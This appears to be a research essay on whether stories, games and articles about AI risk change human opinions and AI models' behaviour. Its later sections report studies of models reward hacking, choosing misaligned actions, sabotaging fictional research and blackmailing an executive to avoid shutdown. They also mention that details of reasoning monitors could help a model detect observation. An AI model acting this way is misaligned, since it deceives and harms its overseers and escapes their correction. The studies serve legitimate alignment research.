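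Averages also don't show which readers take away a different lesson. In *When can Fiction Change the World?*, Underwood describes surveys by the researcher Matthew Schneider-Mayerson of people who had read novels about climate change. Those who were already concerned became alarmed. But conservative and moderate readers of one novel, in which a character betrays and murders another, concluded that you can't trust anyone. They also tended to identify with a ruthless rich man instead of an activist journalist or a poor immigrant. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly conclude that America must beat China to the most powerful AI, which is the "competition" frame that worried Karnofsky.

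### How long the effects last

The average effect in the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues was 0.27 standard deviations immediately after the story and 0.20 after a delay of between a week and two years. Almost all the experiments that tested at both times found that the effect shrank. The difference between the two averages wasn't statistically significant, but it may not show how much effects fade, because many of the delayed results come from different experiments, with different stories and audiences. A story can therefore still influence people after several months, and occasionally after more than a year, but its influence usually weakens.

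This is hard to reconcile with Appel and Richter's claim that effects grow. The difference may be that they measured belief in isolated facts, which readers had little reason to think about again, while most of the later experiments measured opinions on subjects such as vaccination, which people keep hearing about from other sources. If so, the effects of stories about AI are more likely to fade, since a reader in 2026 hears about AI every day.

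The effects of non-fiction fade too, even when it is long. Underwood cites an experiment by Hormes and colleagues (2013) in which first-year psychology students read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a book about where food comes from. Just after finishing it, they were closer to the author's views than students who hadn't read it. A year later, most of the difference had disappeared, although according to the paper's title some of the changes lasted.

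### Articles and talks about AI risk

Two studies from 2026 measured people's views of AI before and after they read or watched non-fiction about its dangers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views of it. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. They analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

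After reading the packet, people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the results would be if views had changed than if they hadn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The evidence favoured no change, by about 7 to 1, in views on whether AI would replace human workers and experts.

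The result for loss of control was inconclusive. One question about it was whether people might become unable to switch off a sufficiently advanced system, which is close to the central claim of most fiction about misaligned AI. The packet clearly made readers think worse of AI in general, but it may not have convinced them that people could lose control of it.

The study was a weak test of the packet because Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. Another 718 participants had read neutral articles about AI, and a comparison with them would have shown how much of the change came from spending half an hour on the subject. For both loss of control and safety testing, they also asked different questions before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the second set of questions on safety testing tended to get more pessimistic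 answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

In the main part of the study, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. This suggests that readers respond more to a text's claims than to its wording, though all the packets were explanatory and none told a story.

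The other study took place at a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, and took questions. Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the median answer rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

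The increase is smaller than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
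| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense if newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. The experts had presumably heard them before, and may have paid more attention to the objections Kestin raised. One objection was that language models might be easier to align than other kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing. But only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to support any conclusion.

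The study had no control group and no later survey. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares discuss most of these problems. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

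### Whether a story beats an essay

Despite these weaknesses, the two studies suggest that plain non-fiction can change people's views of AI within an hour or so, at least temporarily. A novelist therefore needs to know whether a story works better than an essay making the same points. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 experimental comparisons of this kind, and 63 that compared a story with no message or an unrelated one. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with the range of plausible values (95% confidence intervals) in brackets.

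| Outcome | Story compared with nothing or unrelated material | Story compared with a non-story with equivalent information |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Intentions | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Importance of the issue | 0.16 (−0.13 to 0.46) | No studies |
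| All outcomes, including social norms | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |

None of the averages in the last column is statistically significant, so these experiments don't show that stories have an advantage, though they don't rule out a useful one.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, got a more precise answer by combining 14 studies, nearly all about health, that compared the effects of a single story and a non-story, measured immediately and again later. Stories had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 after an average of 62 days, both small but statistically significant. For beliefs, the immediate advantage was 0.02, close to Rahmani and colleagues' result. For fiction, the advantage was 0.07 at first and 0.08 later, neither clearly above zero.

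A steady advantage doesn't mean that the effects last, since the effects of stories and essays could fade at the same rate. The advantage may not be steady either. Oschatz and Marker estimated that it fell by 0.002 for each day of delay, which they describe as close to zero, but over 62 days that would be a fall of about 0.12, or most of the advantage.

They also tested whether transportation explains why stories do better. The stories absorbed people more than the essays and leaflets did, but this accounted for only about 0.01 of the immediate advantage of 0.14. At the later measurement, transportation had no detectable role. Few of the studies measured transportation, so these results don't refute Green and Brock, but they give the theory much less support than its popularity would suggest.

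Most fiction about AI is written, and the evidence on how well written stories persuade is mixed. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a small effect overall and no significant effect for printed stories. Oschatz and Marker found a larger immediate advantage for print than for audio and video, although the difference could be due to chance.

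The results also depend on what a story is compared with. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories were generally more persuasive than the alternatives, but that results were mixed when the alternative was statistics. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health studies, links statistics to beliefs and attitudes and stories to intentions, and advises campaigners to choose whichever suits their aim. On this evidence, a writer who wants people to understand that an AI could pass its safety tests and still be dangerous would probably do as well with a clear essay. A story looks more promising if readers already accept this but haven't decided to act.

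Stories may still have a large advantage in attracting readers. If a novel and an essay are equally persuasive, but ten times as many people read the novel, it changes ten times as many minds. In several of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed, participants enjoyed the story more than the factual version. But people who enjoy a story they were given might not have chosen to read it, and none of the reviewed experiments that compared a story with a non-story let people decide whether to read or watch either one.

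## Experiments on whether games teach and persuade

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of a game about AI alignment, so the best evidence on whether such games teach or persuade comes from games about other subjects. Researchers have tested one of these, a game about poverty, several times. A game might work better than a story because players make the decisions themselves and see the results. But making the decisions can also teach players something the designer didn't intend.

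Teaching and persuading need separate tests, since someone who finishes *Universal Paperclips* may understand the argument and still think the danger is imaginary. *Experiencing poverty in an online simulation* (Hernández-Ramos, Bachen and Raphael, 2019) cites a review of research in higher education as growing evidence that digital games and simulations improve students' motivation, knowledge and ability to apply concepts. It also reports sceptics' objections that games are short and that players may need a careful discussion afterwards to work out what they were meant to learn. People who come across a browser game at home, rather than in class, probably won't have that discussion.

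### Card games about biased AI

Some teachers already use games to teach the ethics of AI. Tandemly's *Transformational Games* summarises a five-day workshop in which 16 girls aged 13 to 18 played two card games with an AI image generator. In Diversity Duel, pairs compete to get the most diverse picture from a prompt whose word limit shrinks from six to four. In Secret Agent, four players build a prompt together, two words at a time, while one of them secretly tries to make the picture more biased. The group then votes on who it was.

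Before playing, 7 of the 16 girls (44%) recognised bias in AI as harmful, and afterwards 13 (81%) did. Tandemly mentions no comparison group, so the rise could have come from something else the girls did or discussed that week.

The measure also fits the lesson poorly. The designers wanted players to learn that an AI system needs some bias to work, and to judge when bias becomes harmful. One girl had clearly learned this, since she said that bias about which gender does a job is very harmful, while bias about which shoes suit a style doesn't matter. She would naturally give a neutral answer to a blunt question about whether bias is harmful, yet Tandemly presents a fall in neutral answers, from nine to two, as a sign of success. Testing an alignment game by asking players only whether AI is dangerous would have the same fault.

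### A game about being poor

An advertising agency designed the game *SPENT* in 2011, with advice from case workers and people living in homeless shelters, to make people more sympathetic to the poor. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who has to find a job and a home and get through 30 days without running out of money. When the car breaks down, paying for the repair may leave too little for rent, but taking the bus may make the player late so often that the boss fires them.

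Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, suspected that a game like this could backfire. Players might come to sympathise with the parent, but because their decisions determine what happens, those who reach the end of the month through good decisions might conclude that poor people could do the same. Earlier research had found that people are harsher towards a group if they think its members could have avoided their situation.

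To test this, Roussos and Dovidio recruited 227 adults online and randomly assigned them to play *SPENT*, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play an unrelated game about preparing a town for a natural disaster. The table gives the average scores afterwards, adjusted for gender, age, income and political views.

| Measure | Unrelated game | Played *SPENT* | Watched *SPENT* |
|---|---|---|---|
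| Sympathetic feelings (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
| Belief that people control whether they are poor (1 to 6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| Warmth towards the poor (1 to 50) | 32.4 | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| Support for policies against poverty (1 to 6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

People who watched *SPENT* differed significantly from the control group on all four measures, while people who played it differed only in their sympathetic feelings. Roussos and Dovidio concluded that watching the game improves attitudes to the poor but playing it doesn't.

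This conclusion is too strong. The players fell between the other two groups on every measure, as they would if playing had a weaker effect, and the experiment had slightly fewer than the 252 participants Roussos and Dovidio had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect. Among the measures in the table, they report a direct comparison of players and watchers only for sympathetic feelings, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also excluded everyone who had watched one of the four recordings, partly because it had produced less sympathy than the others, and this makes watching look more effective.

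The results didn't support their theory either. Players felt more in control of events than watchers did, as expected, but they were no more likely than the control group to think that poor people control their situation. Under the theory, the 45% of players who reached the end of the month should have been the most likely to blame the poor. If anything, they were slightly more sympathetic than those who failed, perhaps because they had spent longer in the game and learned more from it.

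The evidence of harm comes from a second experiment, with 47 students at an Ivy League university. At least a week beforehand, the students answered questions about how far they thought society rewards merit. They then played either *SPENT* or a game about recycling rubbish in Cairo. On average, which game they played made no difference to their attitudes. But among students with little faith in meritocracy, those who played *SPENT* were about 1.5 points colder towards the poor on an 11-point scale than those who played the recycling game. They were also more inclined to blame the poor for their poverty. The attitudes of students who believed in meritocracy barely changed.

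So the game seemed to backfire on the students who were initially most sympathetic. If this effect is real, it's a serious warning to designers, but 47 students is a very small sample for detecting an effect that appears in only some of them. The questionnaire on meritocracy was also unreliable, in that students' answers to its different questions didn't agree well with each other.

Later experiments with *SPENT* mostly had better results. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues found that players were more supportive of policies to help the poor than a control group was, and gave marginally more to charity, but were less likely to sign a petition for a higher minimum wage. Piff and Wiwad (2020) had 164 people play either *SPENT* or a computer version of *Monopoly* for about ten minutes. The *SPENT* players scored 0.78 standard deviations higher on attributing poverty to circumstances and 0.48 lower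 on accepting inequality. They were not clearly more in favour of redistributing income.

*Monopoly* was an odd control because it rewards players for ruining everyone else. Some of the difference may have come from *Monopoly* making people more comfortable with inequality. A larger experiment involved about 600 students, according to *Research uses simulation game to alter beliefs about poverty* (2020). In that experiment, Piff and Wiwad found that *SPENT* players were still less accepting of inequality 155 days later. That is a remarkably long time for the effect of a ten-minute game to last, and other researchers should try to replicate the result.

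The results of these experiments are more consistent than the conclusions drawn from them. Even in Roussos and Dovidio's first experiment, players leaned slightly towards blaming poverty on circumstances. *SPENT* probably makes people think more about why others are poor, and there is little reason to believe it usually backfires. Whether it leads anyone to do something about poverty is much less clear.

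### When a careful player always wins

The idea that players mistake their control in a game for real control is therefore unproven but plausible, and it matters more for games about AI than for games about poverty. Suppose that funding enough safety research always saves the world in an alignment game. A player could reasonably infer that disasters happen only when developers are careless, and that a company that seems careful can be trusted with a very powerful system. But a misaligned system might pass all of a careful company's tests.

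Letting careful players lose sometimes may not be enough, because a player can't learn the odds from a single game. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful play saves the world six times in ten. Of the careful players who try the game once, 60% will see their caution rewarded. The other 40% will see it fail, and many of them will assume they made a mistake. The designer could show players the odds at the end, for example by telling them that 100 people made the same choices and 40 of them lost. This would also be a little like watching other people play, which is the version of *SPENT* that did best in Roussos and Dovidio's experiment.

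Roussos and Dovidio suggest a game in which players experience hardships of poverty that they can't control. A similar game about AI could easily go too far, because people who learn that nothing they do matters have no reason to act. A game about a race between companies would do better to make the result depend on several players, so that each has some influence over it but not enough to decide it alone.

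*Universal Paperclips* avoids the problem differently, by putting the player in control as the AI. A player who carries that feeling of control over into reality will conclude that a capable AI could get its way, which is the point of the game.

### Stories that people write about themselves

The most careful recent experiments on something like a game tested a writing tool. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks users about their lives and then starts a story in which a future event happens to them. The user continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever the user pauses, an AI offers the next few words, which the user can accept or ignore. Like a player, the user has some influence over what happens, but can't win or lose.

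Ashkinaze and colleagues ran one experiment on cuts to science funding, with 1,007 people, and another on cyberattacks against satellites, with 894. In the funding story, the user has to wait 14 months to see a specialist doctor because cuts to training grants have left too few of them. In the satellite story, an attack disrupts the user's ordinary day.

Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story written by an expert. For science funding, the story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, and for satellites, it was a scenario from a NATO workshop. The other group used the same writing tool on an irrelevant subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The first comparison tests whether using the tool works better than reading about the subject, and the second tests whether the subject matters or any writing with an AI would have the same effect. The table gives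 the tool's advantage in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Over reading an expert's story | Over writing about something irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: attitudes to policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: attitudes to policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Subtracting one column from the other gives a rough estimate of the effect of the expert's stories alone. The stories made the risks feel closer by about half a standard deviation, but changed attitudes by only about −0.06 for science funding and 0.13 for satellites. It is evidently much easier to make people feel that a risk concerns them than to change what they want done about it.

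The tool made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed attitudes on satellites far more than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had made up their minds about science funding. News outlets had covered it about 30 times as much as satellites over the previous two years, and political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in people's views on it, compared with 0.7% for satellites. In the science funding experiment, the tool shifted attitudes by 0.32 compared with the expert's story among people who knew little about the subject, and had almost no effect on the rest.

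This explanation is probably right, but the two experiments differed in other ways. After the weak result on science funding, Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced the two attitude questions with seven new ones for the satellite experiment, and these may have been better at detecting a change. They also asked all their questions immediately after the writing, so nobody knows how long either effect lasts.

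The result suggests that the effect of a game about AI depends a good deal on its subject and on whether players have already formed opinions about it. Many people in 2026 already have opinions about whether AI is dangerous, so a game arguing that it is may do no better than the tool did on science funding. Fewer people have an opinion about whether a model can recognise a safety test, so a game about that might change more minds. Participants who disliked AI responded to the tool about as much as those who liked it, so an AI-assisted game needn't put off people who distrust AI.

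Participants' complaints are also useful to designers. Many people said the 14-month wait made the story work, while many others found it hard to believe. One participant in the satellite experiment called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own medical problem that they stopped thinking about science funding. Similarly, a player who experiences an AI disaster as a victim could remember the empty shops but forget what went wrong with the AI.

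### What facilitators saw in *Intelligence Rising*

The organisers of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play about a race between governments and AI companies, have the most experience watching people play a game about advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that large changes in players' beliefs are possible. In their view, many players came to take the idea of drastic change from AI seriously, became more humble about their ability to plan for it, and paid more attention to computer security and computing power. They describe these as facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after the games.

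Some of these impressions are hard to interpret. Players usually started the game worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms and finished it worried about catastrophe. But the AI systems in the game become more powerful every turn, so sensible players would shift their attention this way whatever they believed about the real world. The designers also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. Players who drew that conclusion were treating a rule of the game as evidence. Real progress later turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to the designers' estimates, but the players couldn't have known that it would.

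The facilitators, who had each run 15 to 20 of the games, changed their minds most visibly. They became much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning it, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They attribute these changes to the games. However, they ran the games between 2020 and 2024, when ChatGPT appeared and relations between the United States and China changed, so they cannot separate the influence of the games from that of the news.

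Before a team released its most advanced AI, the facilitator nearly always offered the team a chance to delay for safety. No team ever delayed at that point because of an imminent danger, although many players already knew the arguments about AI risk. This observation is about what players did, so it depends less on interpreting their beliefs. Knowing about the problem was not enough to make players act on it once they were in a race, though they may have been playing to win and might behave differently with real lives at stake.

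Better evidence may be coming. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the organisers survey participants before and after the exercise and intend to publish the results. In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described that work as forthcoming. Such surveys could show whether players' beliefs change, but without a comparison group they couldn't show whether a day of playing does more than a day of reading and talking about the same subject.

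## Whether stories about dangerous AI change how AI models behave

Stories about dangerous AI may influence the models trained on them. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of public text, including novels, fan fiction and scenarios such as *AI 2027*. If much of that text shows AI systems betraying people, a model may learn that AI systems betray people, and stories meant to warn about misalignment could contribute to it. Gwern's story describes something similar, with an AI that reads about paperclip maximisers and starts acting like one.

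The researcher Alex Turner wrote about this idea in 2025 as "self-fulfilling misalignment". Others call it "hyperstition", meaning a fiction that makes itself true. A forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, warns that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make those outcomes more likely. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers study the question.

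The proposed mechanism starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. To predict a passage about a robot whose owner is about to switch it off, the model has to learn what robots in such passages usually do. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer as a helpful assistant and tell it that this assistant is an AI. The assistant mostly does what its developers rewarded in situations that post-training covered, but in unfamiliar ones it may act as AIs in the pretraining text usually do. This could happen even if the model doesn't want anything or mistake stories for fact.

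### Text about AI in general

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested part of this mechanism in 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used a model to write two large sets of fake documents. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which is specification gaming aimed at the score a model receives, and the other described Claude as never doing it. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it, so a model couldn't copy a trick from them.

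Hu and colleagues then gave the trained models tasks that tempted them to cheat. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. The next largest model showed no increase after the first set. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as deception and tampering with the code that graded the answers, though some milder ones remained. In a further experiment, however, they trained some models to be helpful until they showed very little focus on reward, then put them in an environment that rewarded cheating. The models that had earlier been trained on documents about a cheating Claude became much more focused on reward than the others.

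These documents were a far stronger influence than a novel would be because they made claims about Claude by name, totaled about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and came after the model's ordinary pretraining. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Alignment Pretraining* by varying models' training data from the start. They trained four fairly small models on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

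Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations from about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

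| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect. The model had in a sense been trained for the test, with about 2,800 documents for each question they covered, but it did just as well on questions the documents didn't cover.

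The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. Both rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing mentions of AI made a bigger difference, but the filter took out general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so it's unclear which kind of text was responsible.

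Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose pretraining included documents about aligned AI, so most of the benefit of the good examples survived. The model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. But when Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

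These results all come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, with one training run for each condition. Commercial models also get much more post-training, which could weaken these effects further.

### Fiction in particular

Neither study isolates the effect of stories about dangerous AI. The artificial documents in the second study included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and lectures. A direct test would compare a model trained on extra novels about treacherous machines with one trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction.

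Anthropic has blamed portrayals of evil AI for its own models' behavior. In a 2025 experiment, it gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude blackmailed him up to 96% of the time, depending on the version of the test. According to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the researchers had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals.

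In May 2026 Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats*). Elon Musk replied by asking whether it was Yudkowsky's fault, then added "Maybe me too" (Thubron, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already suggested in an essay that an AI might be power-hungry because of a personality "emerging from fiction or pre-training" (quoted in a forum post, *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*).

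*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the announcement, is more cautious, saying that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. The researchers note that Claude's earlier post-training was almost entirely chat, and so didn't prepare it to act on its own with tools such as email. They suggest that in the test it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name, so its good conduct may have been partly tied to the character called Claude.

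Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail or sabotage, but the model's rate of sabotaging the fictional cancer research still fell from more than 65% to about 45%, according to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*.

This is good evidence that fiction can improve a model's behaviour. It's much weaker evidence that stories about dangerous AI caused the problem, since good examples could help whatever the cause was. The model could have learned blackmail from thrillers about people, or from accounts of employees about to lose their jobs. The test also gave the model a secret, a deadline and no honest way out, a setup that thriller readers would expect to lead to blackmail.

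Training Claude on giving ethical advice worked better than training it on stories. Anthropic used three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on stories combined with a large set of documents about Claude's "constitution" (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting points differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

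Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in these tests, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same research. But the company changed several parts of its training, so stories account for only part of the improvement. In later simulations, Anthropic found other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

### Writing more stories about good AI

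If stories about bad AI make models behave worse, stories about good AI might make them behave better. This reason for writing them is separate from the argument that human readers need hopeful examples. Silverbook, in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, guessed that training data contains about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that AI misbehaves in 70% of it. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he thought $7,000 would pay for enough books to double the 300 million words in which AI behaves well.

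Scott Siskind, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, also helped write an article sceptical of the theory that stories about dangerous AI change how AI models behave. The article suggested that if the theory were true, people could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about good AI. Siskind later gave a $5,000 grant for about 5,000 novels. In the grant announcement, reposted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025), he says he thought he was joking when he made the suggestion.

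The novels retell existing plots with a kind AI added. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gets a helpful AI companion. Silverbook explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that he borrowed plots because models are bad at ending stories at the right point. He then produced 40,000 shorter stories about benevolent, angel-like beings, identified by an invented symbol. A model trained on these stories could be told that it was one of the beings, which might avoid the influence of other training data about AI. Some stories, such as those about reducing existential risk, were hard to write because the obvious villain was someone like Doctor Apocalypse, and the project was trying to avoid filling its stories with such characters.

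Tice and colleagues tested 5,219 of the novels and 28,872 of the angel stories and got negative results from both. The artificial documents about high-stakes choices worked far better. Their resemblance to the test questions may explain most of the difference, but novels also spend many of their words on scenery and plot. A model told that it was one of the angelic beings gave fewer misaligned answers than a model with ordinary training, but it had also been trained on filtered text, which could account for some of the improvement.

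In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook wrote that he had become more pessimistic about using fiction to give AI a good character. He suspected that his stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for training. His project has been associated with a 2026 contest for AI-written fiction. In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* (2026), a critic found the first entries he read "not especially good".

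Kutasov and colleagues had more success. Adding about 12,000 stories to their other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described how the AI reached its decisions and stayed calm in difficult conversations, which may have helped, though the researchers aren't sure. They also used a much more capable model.

Even if such stories work, posting them online is an inefficient way to use them. Silverbook's novels total roughly 0.07% of the trillion words he assumed for a training set, and a developer might not include them. A developer that wants to train a model on good examples can add them directly. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last 1% of pretraining.

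### Filtering and labelling

Developers could instead remove stories about bad AI from their training data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering helped, but much less than adding good examples. Doing both reduced misaligned answers on the covered questions to 4%, compared with 9% for good examples alone. However, the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining documents, and the resulting model scored worse on some tests for unpleasant personality traits, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

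The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so hiding every bad option from a model may be a mistake. Filtering makes more sense for practical information, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which Tice and colleagues suggest could help the model work out when someone is watching. A novelist who describes such methods accurately may therefore do more harm than one who makes up a story about a robot that kills people.

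Developers could keep the stories in the training data but label them as examples of unwanted behaviour, then later ask the model for the wanted kind. Turner has proposed a version of this called conditional pretraining. It could let a model learn from dark fiction without encouraging it to imitate the villain, but neither Tice and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues tested it. Writers could label their own stories, but this would help only if developers looked for the labels.

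### Carrying on as before

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defends its decision to keep publishing. The group, which has an obvious interest in justifying its own work, argues that post-training affects a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that training on hard tasks can encourage power-seeking even without stories. It also calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" of existing text.

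The first argument now looks overstated. Post-training removed most of the harm in the 2025 experiment, but the blackmail research suggests that pretraining still affects how models behave in situations that post-training doesn't cover. Developers keep giving models new kinds of work, so post-training will probably keep missing some situations.

A stronger argument is that one more novel should make no measurable difference to a model because it adds so little text. Tice and colleagues added over five billion tokens about misaligned AI to a model's training data, equivalent to roughly 40,000 novels of 100,000 words. This raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on some questions, and the increase disappeared after post-training. However, a famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because thousands of people discuss it online. A fixed number of documents may also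 be able to influence a model however much other text it is trained on, which Tice and colleagues leave as an open question.

On present evidence, a writer with something useful to tell people about AI shouldn't abandon a story for fear of what a model might learn from it. Developers choose what their models are trained on, and they have much better ways to deal with the problem. One sensible precaution is not to name a treacherous AI after a real model. The documents that made Claude cheat more often were about Claude, and a future model is more likely to identify with a character that shares its name.

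## Surveys of how people came to AI safety

Stories can also affect the future of AI by bringing people into the field. In three surveys, members of overlapping communities reported how they got involved. One survey covers users of LessWrong, the online forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. Another covers people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and counts AI risk among its main causes. The third covers about 200 people whom a foundation selected as promising. None is a sample of AI safety researchers, though many researchers have been part of one of these communities.

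### The LessWrong census

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's users in most years since 2009. The newest results are from the 2024 census, in which 57 of the 260 people who answered the question (21.9%) said they had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. It was the most common answer, nearly ten years after Yudkowsky finished the novel. In 2023 the figure was 149 out of 523, or 28.5%.

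| How people found LessWrong | 2023, everyone | 2023, without those who joined over five years earlier | 2024, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 28.5% | 21.5% | 21.9% |
| Scott Siskind's blogs | 16.3% | 18.5% | 17.3% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| Another blog | 9.6% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Already there when it started | 7.8% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| A search engine | 7.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| An effective altruism site | 4.0% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
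| Number who answered | 523 | 302 | 260 |

The current organiser, who goes by Screwtape, ran another census that closed in January 2026. He wrote in *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) that he planned to publish an analysis later that month, but LessWrong's survey index, *Surveys*, still listed no results in June.

The novel's influence has declined but not disappeared. Of the 221 people who had joined more than five years before the 2023 census (the table's first column minus its second), 84 (38%) came through HPMOR. The share among more recent arrivals was 21.5%, even though nearly all of them must have joined after the last chapter appeared.

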